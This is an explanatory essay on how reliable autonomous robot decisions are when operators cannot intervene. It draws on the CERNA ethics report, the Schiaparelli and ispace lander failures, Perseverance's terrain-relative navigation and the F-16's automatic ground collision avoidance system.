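# Robots that must decide without their operator: how reliable the decisions are and what limits to set

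## What it means for a robot to decide without its operator

A robot is a machine that uses sensor data to work out what is around it, chooses an action and carries it out in the physical world. Many robots work under an operator, a trained person who supervises the machine and can normally direct or stop it. Drone pilots in ground stations and surgeons guiding robotic arms are operators. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, who has no training in how it works, is only a user. Operators usually delegate some decisions to the robot, such as how to hold a course between two points, and keep others, such as judging what a camera image shows. A delegated decision is one that the robot makes and carries out without a human approving it at that moment.

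An operator can usually step in when a delegated decision looks wrong. But if a car has to brake within a second, or a drone loses its radio link behind a hill, nobody can correct or stop the robot. Until the operator can intervene again, the robot relies on what its designers built into it.

CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) devotes a single sentence to robots that must decide without their operator. CERNA is a French advisory commission on research ethics in the digital sciences, which Allistene, an alliance of French research institutions, founded at the end of 2012. The commission supposes that, at least for a moment, the robot makes all the decisions and no human can intervene, because the robot must react quickly or communication with the operator is difficult. It asks how relevant and reliable the knowledge and algorithms behind those decisions are, and what limits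 they have. Its only example is an armed robot, and it asks on what basis the robot would decide to open fire.

Three years later, *CERNA Mission and Context* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017) summarised the report in English for a robotics magazine. It kept the question but left out the armed robot, and it referred to an absence of communication where the French refers to difficulties of communication. The French wording is better, because a link that is delayed by several seconds or lacks the bandwidth for video can leave a robot to decide without its operator just as a lost link can.

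CERNA wrote for researchers who design robots. It declined on principle to set new norms, which it expected to go out of date quickly, so the commission's seven recommendations on autonomy include no figure for how reliable a robot must be.

### From sensor reading to action

CERNA defines a robot by four capacities, which follow the order of a decision: acquiring data, interpreting them, deciding, and acting. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation in nearly the same way, so that designers can choose how far to automate each stage. Without an operator, designers lose that choice because all four stages run on the machine, and nobody is there to catch an error in an early stage before it passes into the later ones.

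A robot needs prior knowledge even to interpret its sensor readings. A laser rangefinder calculates distance from the time its light takes to return, on the assumption that the light came straight back from the object. An inertial sensor measures only acceleration. Software adds up the accelerations to get a speed, then adds up the speeds to get a position, so it needs a correct starting point, and small errors grow. A constant error *b* in the acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. For example, an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate 18 metres off after one minute.

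At the interpretation stage, the program turns readings into objects and situations. Its prior knowledge at this stage consists of categories that designers wrote in or that it learned from examples, plus whatever context the robot has. CERNA calls interpreting scenes a hard and unsolved problem, because context can radically change what the same data mean. Designers also choose in advance which information to extract, based on the robot's purpose, so a driverless car and a household robot would keep different information from the same scene.

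The program then chooses what to do by predicting the results of several possible actions and comparing them, using maps, physical laws, rules, constraints and a goal that usually came from a human. The output may be a plan that assumes the world will behave as expected, which the robot recalculates when something changes, such as an obstacle appearing. It may instead be a policy, which specifies an action for each of several foreseeable scenarios, taking their probabilities into account. Both lack a suitable action for a scenario that neither the designers nor the program's models allowed for.

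The last step, action, also depends on a model, one of the robot's own body that covers details such as how long the brakes take to engage and how well the wheels grip. CERNA notes that actions can be imprecise or fail, since nobody can model every interaction between a machine and its surroundings. The sensors detect the result and the cycle starts again.

In the lecture *Robots et éthique*, Tessier (2017), a member of the commission, drew this cycle and asked whether the models that interpret the situation are valid and relevant, whether they can distinguish similar situations, and what a "good" decision is. Testing can't answer the last question, because somebody first has to decide what the robot should be trying to achieve.

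### Relevance and reliability

CERNA's lexicon has no entry for "reliability" or "relevance", the two key words in its question. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time in stated conditions. Relevance is how well the robot's models, maps, data and rules match the situation it is in.

Suppose engineers have tested a delivery robot's route planner on a million pairs of addresses, and it found the shortest route on its map every time. Then the city closes a footbridge. The planner still sends the robot to the bridge, even though the code has no fault, and another million tests on the same map would produce the same route. The program is highly reliable, but its map is out of date. A robot can also have a map from this morning and a program that crashes on one trip in fifty.

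More testing improves an engineer's knowledge of how a program behaves under the test conditions, but it can't reveal that conditions have since changed. Statistical estimates of reliability also hold only for situations like those in the trials. If a bridge on the route has closed, an operator watching the camera would see the barrier and send the robot another way. This corrects for the changed conditions, though the operator probably wouldn't think of it that way. A robot on its own needs a plausibility check, a test of whether an estimate is physically possible or agrees with other evidence. It might compare the camera image with the map, but that requires a model of what a closed bridge looks like, and the model may also be out of date.

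### What the commission recommends

Four of the recommendations apply directly to a robot in this position. Researchers should evaluate the programs for perception, interpretation and decision, and make their limits explicit. Grinbaum and colleagues say this covers how faithfully the models represent reality, what assumptions they contain, and what criteria the program uses to compute a decision. For the delivery robot, this should include the date of the map, so that somebody can check it before sending the robot out.

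Another recommendation is that researchers should establish how well the software can distinguish similar situations, especially when the action depends on that distinction alone. In war, the hard case is telling a combatant from a non-combatant, which *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics* (Chatila, 2015) gives as an example of a limit that designers should define. On a street, it may be telling a pedestrian waiting at the kerb from one about to step off, when half a second of sensor data looks much the same for both. CERNA adds that researchers must assess how the software handles uncertainty. If the interpretation stage passes on only the label "waiting" and discards the odds of 55 to 45 (again illustrative), the program that chooses the speed lacks the information most important to that choice.

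To make robots predictable, CERNA wants researchers to analyse the human and the robot as one system and examine every state it can reach. The analysis should include uncertain interpretations, uncertain actions, and failures on either side. Nobody can check every state of a complex robot one at a time, since thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion combinations. Designers therefore have to reason about groups of states, or restrict the robot so that fewer states can occur.

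Finally, designers should make the robot's actions traceable by building in tools that record and explain them. If the robot went left around an obstacle, an engineer should be able to follow the calculation behind that choice. CERNA concedes that complete tracing is impossible, partly because computability theory rules out a general method for explaining the results of programs, and partly because results depend on imprecise inputs and on numerical constants whose effects are hard to determine. But when a robot has acted alone, a partial record may be the only evidence of why it did what it did. That record has to be stored on board because the robot can't send logs while the link is down.

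CERNA recommends that a robot not make decisions without the operator's knowledge, so that the operator never believes it is in one state when it is in another. Nobody can guarantee this during a lost link, when commands or data no longer pass between robot and operator. The nearest substitute is for the operator to know beforehand what the robot will do, which makes predictability even more important.

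Chatila's advice has the same difficulty. He tells researchers to "always enable human takeover" and says that robots shouldn't take complex decisions involving judgment. Both are sensible while a human is within reach. But if a situation calls for judgment and the operator is gone, the robot will still do something, so people have to apply the advice earlier, when they choose where to send the robot and how to limit what it may do alone.

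### How a robot comes to be alone

In the simplest case, the link works and the operator is paying attention, but the robot must decide faster than any human could. Designers can usually predict this by arithmetic.

A cut link is harder to foresee, and the robot also has to detect it. Silence may mean the radio has failed or the operator has nothing to say. Engineers therefore often have the robot and the operator's station exchange a small signal at regular intervals, so that a missing signal is evidence of a fault. Even then, the robot cannot predict how long the interruption will last.

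With signal delay, the link still works, but every message arrives late. The operator sees the robot's situation as it was earlier, and it has changed by the time a command reaches the robot. Engineers can calculate the delay in advance over interplanetary distances, but on a busy mobile network it may vary from one second to the next.

The operator may also fail. Suppose one person supervises twenty robots and all of them ask a question at once. If each answer takes thirty seconds, the last robot will wait more than nine minutes. Stress can also make an operator fail with a single machine. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2024) reports an experiment at the French aeronautical institute ISAE in which a conflict with the machine led the operator to persist with the same behaviour (perseveration) and attend to too narrow a part of the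 situation (attentional tunnelling). An operator in that state may be unable to correct the robot despite being present and connected.

CERNA asks whether a machine may take control from an operator impaired by workload, stress or emotion, and on what objective basis. Tessier and Dehais discuss inferring the impairment from physiological and behavioural measurements. The machine would have to interpret these measurements, and could make the same errors as in its other interpretations. It could miss an impairment and leave a struggling operator in charge, or detect one wrongly and shut out a capable operator.

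### A time budget

Suppose that a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and that a remote operator has to notice a danger and press the brake. The distance the car covers before braking begins is

*d* = *v* × (*t*<sub>link</sub> + *t*<sub>human</sub>)

where *v* is the speed, *t*<sub>link</sub> the total delay in sending the picture out and the command back, and *t*<sub>human</sub> the operator's reaction time. With an illustrative 0.25 seconds for the link and 1.5 seconds for the human, the car covers about 31 metres. The human accounts for nearly 27 of them, so even a perfect network would save only four or five.

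At an illustrative deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, braking adds another 23 metres, for a total of 54. A program on board that reacts in 0.3 seconds would stop the car in about 28 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the program can stop in time, but a car controlled by the remote operator would still be doing about 31 mph when it reached the pedestrian. This is a strong argument for delegating the decision to the program, provided that it correctly interprets what is in front of the car and doesn't, for example, mistake the pedestrian for a shadow.

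Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, as the distance varies between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres. If the delay is ten minutes each way, an engineer on Earth who sees a rock in a rover's path is looking at a picture ten minutes old, and an order to stop takes another ten minutes to arrive. Even if the engineer reacts instantly, the total delay is 1,200 seconds, nearly 700 times the car's. A rover moving at 4 centimetres per second (an illustrative speed) would cover 48 metres in that time, further than the car.

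A Mars rover can tolerate a twenty-minute communication delay because it can stop and wait. Engineers send it goals and simulate its routes in advance on models of the terrain, as CERNA describes for Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, and the rover classifies the ground and steers round rocks by itself over fairly short stretches. A spacecraft falling towards the surface can't pause for instructions. Whether a robot must decide without its operator depends on how the delay compares with the time it can safely wait, and on a road even a quarter of a second can be too long.

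### Doing nothing

A robot cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing until its operator returns, because "doing nothing" is still some physical behaviour. A car may brake to a halt or hold its last speed, and a small drone may hover until its battery runs out. If the designers wrote no instruction for losing contact with the operator, the motors may keep running on the last command they received, which is also a result of how the machine was built.

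Planning is often too slow for real-time reactions, as CERNA points out, so most robots combine a planner with ready-made responses that sensor signals trigger directly. The commission says that a purely reactive robot makes no decision at all. That's right in the sense that the designers made the decision earlier, perhaps by years, for a situation they had to imagine.

The same holds for a fallback, the behaviour that designers prescribe for when a robot cannot continue normally. Stopping is usually harmless in a warehouse aisle but can be deadly on a level crossing, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. Designers must also decide how long the signal must be lost before the fallback begins. A car travelling at 40 mph covers 36 metres without supervision during a two-second wait, but a much shorter wait would make it brake at every brief interruption.

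Designers even have to decide what a robot should do when its operator doesn't answer. Suppose a robot asks permission to act and gets no reply for ten seconds. Its designer may have programmed it to treat silence as either refusal or consent. If it treats silence as consent, it will act whether the operator considered the request and let it pass or never received it.

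## Schiaparelli, the Mars lander that acted on a false altitude (2016)

On 19 October 2016, a test lander called Schiaparelli entered the atmosphere of Mars. The European Space Agency (ESA) had sent it to try out the entry, descent and landing for a later mission. Mars was about 175 million kilometres away that day, so a radio signal took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth. The descent should have lasted about six minutes, and the lander had already crashed when the first signal from its entry arrived.

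Toni Tolker-Nielsen, ESA's inspector general, chaired the inquiry. His report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), reconstructs the descent to the second from data Schiaparelli transmitted on the way down. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) adds the heights at which the parachute opened and the heat shield came off.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Accelerometers detect the atmosphere |
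| 14:45:23 | Parachute opens, 12 km up, at 1,730 km/h |
| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield drops away at 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | Radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | Software accepts the radar data despite a failed check |
| 14:46:49 | Parachute and back shell separate |
| 14:46:51 | Braking thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop, about 3.7 km up |
| 14:47:28 | Impact at about 150 metres per second |
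| 14:48:05 | Planned landing time |

### From a swinging parachute to a negative altitude

Schiaparelli's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and its guidance software added up those rates to estimate the lander's attitude, or the direction it pointed. When the parachute filled, the lander began to swing beneath it about two and a half times a second and briefly turned faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor saturated, meaning its output reached the top of its scale, and it set a flag to mark the reading as out of range.

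For as long as the flag stayed up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth, so most of the turning cancelled out. The resulting attitude error was roughly

error = *ω*<sub>max</sub> × *T* − (net turn of the lander)

where *ω*<sub>max</sub> is the highest measurable rate and *T* is how long the flag stayed up. The error came to about 165 degrees. With an illustrative limit of 180 degrees per second and no net turn, that takes only 0.92 seconds. The swinging soon died down to less than 3 degrees and Schiaparelli descended normally, but according to the software's estimate it was now almost upside down.

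The wrong estimate did no harm for almost a minute, because a timer released the heat shield. Then the radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. Since the radar measures along the lander's own axis, the software had to convert that distance *r* into a height *h*, using the estimated angle *θ* between the axis and the vertical:

*h* = *r* cos *θ*

When the lander hangs straight down, the cosine is 1 and the height equals the radar distance. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so a radar distance of, say, 4 kilometres becomes a height of −3.9 kilometres.

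The software compared the radar data with the inertial data, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. Because landing without the radar was impossible, the designers had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after five seconds. It did so, and continued to combine the correct distances with the wrong attitude estimate.

The next step in the program was to release the parachute once the altitude fell below a calculated limit, and a negative altitude met that condition at once. The thrusters then started. The rule for stopping them used the lander's energy, which per kilogram is

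*E* = ½*v*² + *gh*

where *v* is the speed and *g*, the gravity on Mars, is about 3.7 metres per second squared. With the illustrative height of minus 3.9 kilometres, the second term is about −14,400 joules, and the lander would have had to be falling at 170 metres per second just to bring the total up to zero. So the energy was already far below the threshold for switching off. The thrusters ran for three seconds, the shortest burn that the control logic permitted, instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The computer then started the systems meant for use on the ground while Schiaparelli fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres.

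### What the designers had assumed

The project's computer model of the parachute left out the pulsing of the canopy's area when it opens at supersonic speed. The inquiry board concluded that this pulsing could by itself explain the violent swinging. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) simulated the opening with a more detailed model, and in a significant number of runs the lander turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The project's own simulations had also produced a case in which the lander turned faster than 150 degrees per second, but the engineers didn't follow it up by simulating the worst plausible conditions together. They expected the rates to stay within the gyroscopes' range, so they made no plan for saturation.

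They had also assumed that the saturation flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds. Nobody recorded the real figure when the project accepted the sensor from its supplier, and nobody later tested how the sensor behaved in saturation. At the illustrative rate used above, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of less than 3 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would then probably have succeeded, and that the other root causes would probably never have come to light. ESA could then have used the same faulty parachute model on its next mission.

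### The missing checks

Checking for a negative altitude would have exposed the error, since a lander under a parachute can't be below the ground, but nothing on board did this. The inquiry recommends this check and several others. One would reject a change in altitude from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. Another would compare the altitude with the timeline that engineers calculated before the flight. The lander could also have checked its attitude against the radar, which was receiving echoes from the surface and could not have done so if it had been pointing at the sky.

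Finding the error would not have been enough to land, however. The software had already found a conflict between its sensors, but it had no better option to switch to. The board thought the equipment on board could still have landed the craft, with a back-up mode that used the radar to work out the lander's tilt from the vertical, but the project had not written one. Short of money, the project had replaced duplicated electronics with a single set. Tolker-Nielsen says this allowed shortcuts in fault handling when the project was under pressure to meet the launch date. The board did not accept the single set as an excuse, because different sensors already provided partly overlapping data.

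### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R, on 26 April 2023 because the software rejected a correct altitude measurement. According to ispace (2023), the lander flew over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude jumped as the ground dropped away. To protect against a faulty sensor, the software was programmed to reject any measurement too far from its own estimate. It classified the jump as a fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

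Hakuto-R completed its braking as planned, slowing to less than one metre per second in an upright position, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface when its software estimated its altitude as zero. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

The filter's rule of rejecting sudden jumps might have worked well over a plain. It became unsuitable partly because ispace changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route.

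A working link didn't save the lander either. The Moon is little more than a light-second away and ispace had flight data from the descent, but the company says the operation matched expectations until about the scheduled landing time. Controllers who see the same wrong estimate that the computer is using have little reason to intervene, even if they can.

### Too weak or too strict

Hakuto-R's filter can be written as a simple rule: reject the measurement if

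|measured altitude − estimated altitude| > *L*

Suppose, for illustration, that the designers set the limit *L* at 1 kilometre. The filter will reject an altimeter reading that is 2 kilometres too high, but it will also reject a correct reading over a 3-kilometre cliff. If they raise *L* to 4 kilometres, the filter will accept both readings, and the faulty one would make the lander brake too late. When real terrain can change the reading by as much as a faulty sensor can, no value of *L* separates the two, and the designers need other evidence, such as a map that shows where the cliff is.

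Engineers distinguish false alarms, where a system acts on a danger that isn't there, from missed alarms, where it fails to act on a real one. Stricter limits produce more false alarms and fewer missed ones. Hakuto-R's filter raised a false alarm about its altimeter. Schiaparelli had no test of the altitude itself, and the comparison that did fail could delay the use of the radar but could not stop the landing sequence from running on bad data.

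The two landers shared a more specific weakness. In each, a comparison showed that two values disagreed, and the designers had assumed that the altimeter would be at fault, but both altimeters were right. Comparing two sources can't show which one is wrong, so each lander relied on a guess its designers had made before launch about which was more likely to fail.

A filter that ignores a sensor can also go on rejecting correct measurements, because without new data its estimate stays wrong and each correct measurement fails the same test. One remedy is to readmit the sensor after a time, as Schiaparelli's five-second rule did. That might have saved Hakuto-R, which was upright and lacked only the true distance to the ground. On Schiaparelli, however, the rule fed true distances into a calculation that used a false angle. A rule for resolving conflicts between sources therefore needs testing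 with each source wrong in turn, but Schiaparelli's designers had considered only a faulty radar.

### A rangefinder that answered too late

ispace's second lander, Resilience, hit the Moon on 6 June 2025, again without a proper measurement of its altitude. This time, ispace (2025) attributed the failure to the laser rangefinder's hardware and ruled out the landing software. Valid measurements arrived late, and the company thought it likely that the device had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Officials also said that the software fixes made after 2023 had worked, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports.

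The laser rangefinder on ispace's Resilience Moon lander gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile up, according to Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended at a height of 193 metres, with Resilience still moving at 42 metres per second. According to Spaceflight Now's *ispace's Resilience lander crash lands on the Moon*, the lander was supposed to slow to 33 metres per second by a height of one kilometre and to walking pace by 10 metres. That requires an average deceleration of about 0.6 metres per second squared between those heights. Stopping from 42 metres per second in 193 metres requires about 4.6 metres per second squared, roughly eight times as much.

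A plausibility check can reject a bad measurement but can't supply a missing one. Outside experts who reviewed the crash for ispace considered the wider system as well as the rangefinder. Their seven recommendations, listed in the company's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include more testing, a better process for choosing suppliers, and better fault detection and recovery. They also told ispace to add terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander finds its position by comparing the ground below with a map.

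### How Mars 2020 matched the ground to a map

NASA's Mars 2020 mission used terrain-relative navigation to land the Perseverance rover in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. NASA had earlier considered the site too dangerous because cliffs, dunes and rocks covered much of it. With tracking from Earth, the lander's estimated position could be off by up to 3.2 kilometres, far too much for picking a path between hazards.

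Before the flight, engineers made maps of the crater from orbital photographs. During the descent, a camera photographed the ground from about 4,200 metres down to about 2,000. The computer used its estimates of altitude and attitude to redraw each picture as it would look from straight above, at the map's scale. It then slid small patches of the picture across the map to find where each patch fitted best.

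JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes two rounds of matching pictures to a map. In the coarse round, the computer looked for 15 landmarks across three pictures, searching map areas 1,024 pixels wide. At 12 metres per pixel, each area was more than 12 kilometres wide, enough to contain the initial position error in every direction. Once the position was roughly known, the fine round matched up to 150 landmarks in each picture, searching areas 100 pixels wide on a map with 6 metres per pixel. The computer combined the matches with inertial data and brought the position error below 40 metres.

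Some matches were bound to be wrong, because different patches of Martian ground can look alike. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) shows a step in each round that removes outliers, the matches that don't fit the rest. A plausibility check has far more data to work with here than in either of the failed landers, because a picture can have up to 150 matches and a few false ones stand out among them.

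A second program held a map of hazards, which engineers had marked in advance from the orbital pictures. It chose the safest spot the lander could reach with its remaining fuel. If the vision system had produced nothing, the older landing system, inherited from the Curiosity rover, could still have landed but could not have steered around the hazards. Johnson's slides describe this as an interface that "does no harm".

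The engineers tested the vision system in the laboratory, in simulation and in flight. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) describes early helicopter flights over varied ground. A helicopter doesn't descend like a Mars lander, so in 2014 the team flew the system twice in the Mojave Desert on a small rocket that took off and landed vertically. In 2019 a copy of the final version flew on a helicopter over Death Valley. The team also simulated thousands of landings, according to NASA's *Terrain Relative Navigation*. Johnson explains that the field tests were used partly to check the simulator's models against real ground and light. Schiaparelli's project had also run many simulations, but with a parachute model that nobody had adequately checked against supersonic behaviour. Tolker-Nielsen notes that even a high-altitude drop test the project cancelled would not have revealed the mistake, because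 the test was subsonic and the pulsing becomes severe at around twice the speed of sound.

### Programs that ran as written

ESA's software specialists examined Schiaparelli's flight program and found that it had performed as expected, meaning that it did what the specification called for. It even reproduced a sign error caused by an incomplete requirement, though the error made no difference to the crash. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) uses Schiaparelli to point out that if a specification doesn't allow for a larger-than-expected measurement, there is no reason to expect software verification to reveal the problem. Hakuto-R's filter also did what its designers wrote it to do. Both were failures of relevance, because the model in Schiaparelli's program did not fit the parachute and the one in Hakuto-R's did not fit the ground. Resilience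 had a failure of reliability, since the rangefinder itself didn't perform.

The Mars 2020 software depended just as heavily on its models. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) notes that the software assumed a flat surface and a map covering the site. It also needed a roughly correct attitude to redraw its pictures for matching to the map, so an error like Schiaparelli's would have ruined the matching. But the engineers had written down the operating conditions for which they had designed and tested the system. According to Johnson, the ground must vary in height by less than 150 metres and slope by less than 15 degrees, the sun must be between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, and the lander must turn more slowly than 50 degrees per second. Anyone proposing a new landing site could check it against that list, which would rule out a site with a 3-kilometre cliff.

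*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that Perseverance landed 5 metres from the point its computer had selected, against a requirement of 60 metres. One good landing is weak evidence of reliability, and Schiaparelli might have had one too if its sensor's flag had cleared sooner. The comparison with the forecast is stronger evidence. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) gives a prediction of 33 metres, made before the landing by adding up the expected errors from the map, the navigation and the steering. When the team repeated the analysis with data from the descent, it gave 8.53 metres or better, close to what the photographs showed. This agreement supports the models as well as the result, though only for the conditions at Jezero that afternoon.

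## Auto GCAS, the fighter-jet system that takes over to avoid the ground

Many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a map of the ground and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, a program that takes the controls from the pilot when the jet is about to crash. It entered service in late 2014. The operator sits in the cockpit, so there is no radio link to lose. But a pilot can faint in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long, leaving nobody flying the jet for a few seconds.

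Engineers use the term "controlled flight into terrain" for crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air Force Materiel Command counted 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost this way in roughly three decades after the jet entered service in 1979. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses but 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). One likely reason is that a pilot who hasn't noticed the danger doesn't eject.

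*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him, and his instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. The instructor told Air Combat Command that at first he couldn't tell whether the system or the student had saved the jet. They worked it out afterwards from the recording of the cockpit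 display.

### Finding the last safe moment

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors. It combines GPS data with stored maps of terrain height, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by Skoog, who managed the test project at NASA, shows how the program uses the data and maps.

The system first selects a fan-shaped or circular area of the map around and ahead of the jet and sorts the height points there by distance. It keeps only the highest point in each band of distances. This gives a two-dimensional profile, like a skyline, that may show the ground as higher than it is in places but never leaves out a peak that is on the map.

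The program then predicts the path the jet would take if a recovery began immediately. In this prediction, the jet continues as before for a short delay, then the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and climbs away. The prediction accounts for the jet's weight, load and available thrust. As long as the predicted path clears the skyline by a set margin, the pilot keeps control and the program repeats the calculation. When the path no longer clears the skyline by that margin, the recovery starts.

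A simplified version shows where the trigger time comes from. Suppose the ground is flat and the jet dives at a constant speed *v* and an angle *γ* below the horizontal. During the delay and the roll, which together last *t*<sub>r</sub> seconds, it loses a height of

*h*<sub>1</sub> = *v* sin *γ* × *t*<sub>r</sub>

During the pull-up, the wings produce a force of five times the jet's weight. Gravity cancels at most one of those five, which leaves at least 4*g* to bend the path upward. The path then has a radius of at most *R* = *v*²/4*g*, and before the jet is level it loses a further

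*h*<sub>2</sub> = *R*(1 − cos *γ*)

With a safety margin *b*, the recovery has to begin when the jet's height falls to *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + *b*.

In an illustrative case, a jet dives at 45 degrees at 200 metres per second, so it loses 141 metres of height every second. If the delay and roll take 1.2 seconds, the jet loses about 170 metres during them and another 299 in the pull-up. Adding a 50-metre margin gives a trigger height of about 520 metres. A jet 1,000 metres up would reach that height in 3.4 seconds. If the pilot pulled out of the dive before then, the predicted path would rise and the system would never act.

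Engineers express the remaining margin as the longest time, in seconds, that the recovery could be delayed without the jet hitting the ground. In the example, the 50-metre margin equals 0.35 seconds. Skoog prefers time to distance because it accounts for the jet's speed and dive angle. During a 1.5-second delay, the jet loses 212 metres of height in the 45-degree dive but only 52 metres in a 10-degree dive at the same speed.

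The figure of 1.5 seconds comes from a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers concluded that an alert pilot would already have pulled up before an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, and so should never notice the system. The designers had to set the trigger later than that 1.5-second mark but early enough for the jet to clear the ground.

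Acting this late also means that the program doesn't have to infer what the pilot intends. Five seconds before impact, a dive may be an attack run that the pilot is about to break off. At the last safe moment, the jet has to pull up whatever the pilot intends. Acting then leaves no time for a second attempt. Waiting is safe only if the fallback will still work at the end of the wait. Uber's test car, with its built-in delay before emergency braking, did not meet that condition in 2018.

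Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre, so engineers could check it thoroughly in advance and pilots recognise it from their training. A related system that prevents mid-air collisions chooses among nine, because an aircraft may have to dodge in any direction. When a system has several manoeuvres, a common approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it.

### Why preventing crashes comes last

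Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

That makes sense even for a system meant to prevent crashes, because it runs throughout thousands of flights that need no help. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in 100,000 would end in a crash without the system, and that it takes over when it shouldn't on one flight in 1,000. It would then take over wrongly 100 times for every crash it prevented, and some of those takeovers could cause accidents. Pilots would also stop trusting it. One pilot told researchers during its development that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

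"Do no harm" therefore became a list of situations in which Auto GCAS must not act. According to Hobbs and colleagues, these include refuelling in the air, flying too slowly, and flying with the nose so high that a pull-up could make the pilot lose control. Auto GCAS must also not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty inertial navigation system, which could lead Auto GCAS to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Schiaparelli's software had this kind of error when it calculated that the lander was almost upside down. Auto GCAS has hardware and software checks for such faults, including checks that incoming data are within a reasonable range.

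The system does not intervene during landings, to avoid impeding the pilot. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

Each of these exceptions adds missed alarms. The designers could accept that because an inactive Auto GCAS leaves a pilot no worse off than before the system existed. An uncrewed jet has no pilot to fall back on, so the same exceptions would be harder to justify. The right balance between missed and false alarms also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. An elevator door can reopen for a person who isn't there, and the passengers lose a few seconds.

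### Tests, saves and gaps

Engineers had spent 22 years developing collision avoidance on an experimental F-16 by the time the project tested the production version. Skoog reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots, and says the system saved the test aircraft in 1995.

For the new tests, the team simulated every run before flying it. The first runs left the crew at least four seconds to recover if the system did nothing, and later runs reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The plan covered dives of up to 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, and different loads and terrain. If the control room called an abort, the pilot would start the recovery by hand. The final flight in this phase was the 103rd. By then, the programme had logged 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

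The most quoted result is that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 ground collisions, a figure from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Hobbs and colleagues refer to the system's "98% reliability". The laboratory's figure is easy to mistake for the chance that the system will behave correctly on a particular flight, but that chance also depends on false alarms.

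The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin claims 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company described those numbers as "at least" 12 and 13 when it announced a contract for Israeli F-16s.

The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) counts 11 F-16s and 15 people saved. The number of people may include three further pilots whose landings the Air Force Safety Center attributes to software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a disagreement over three incidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin considers only the 2020 incident, in Alaska, a definite save. Such disputes are hard to avoid because nobody can replay the flight without the system to see whether the pilot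 would have recovered in time. Even so, about a dozen reported saves are much stronger evidence of reliability than one successful landing on Mars.

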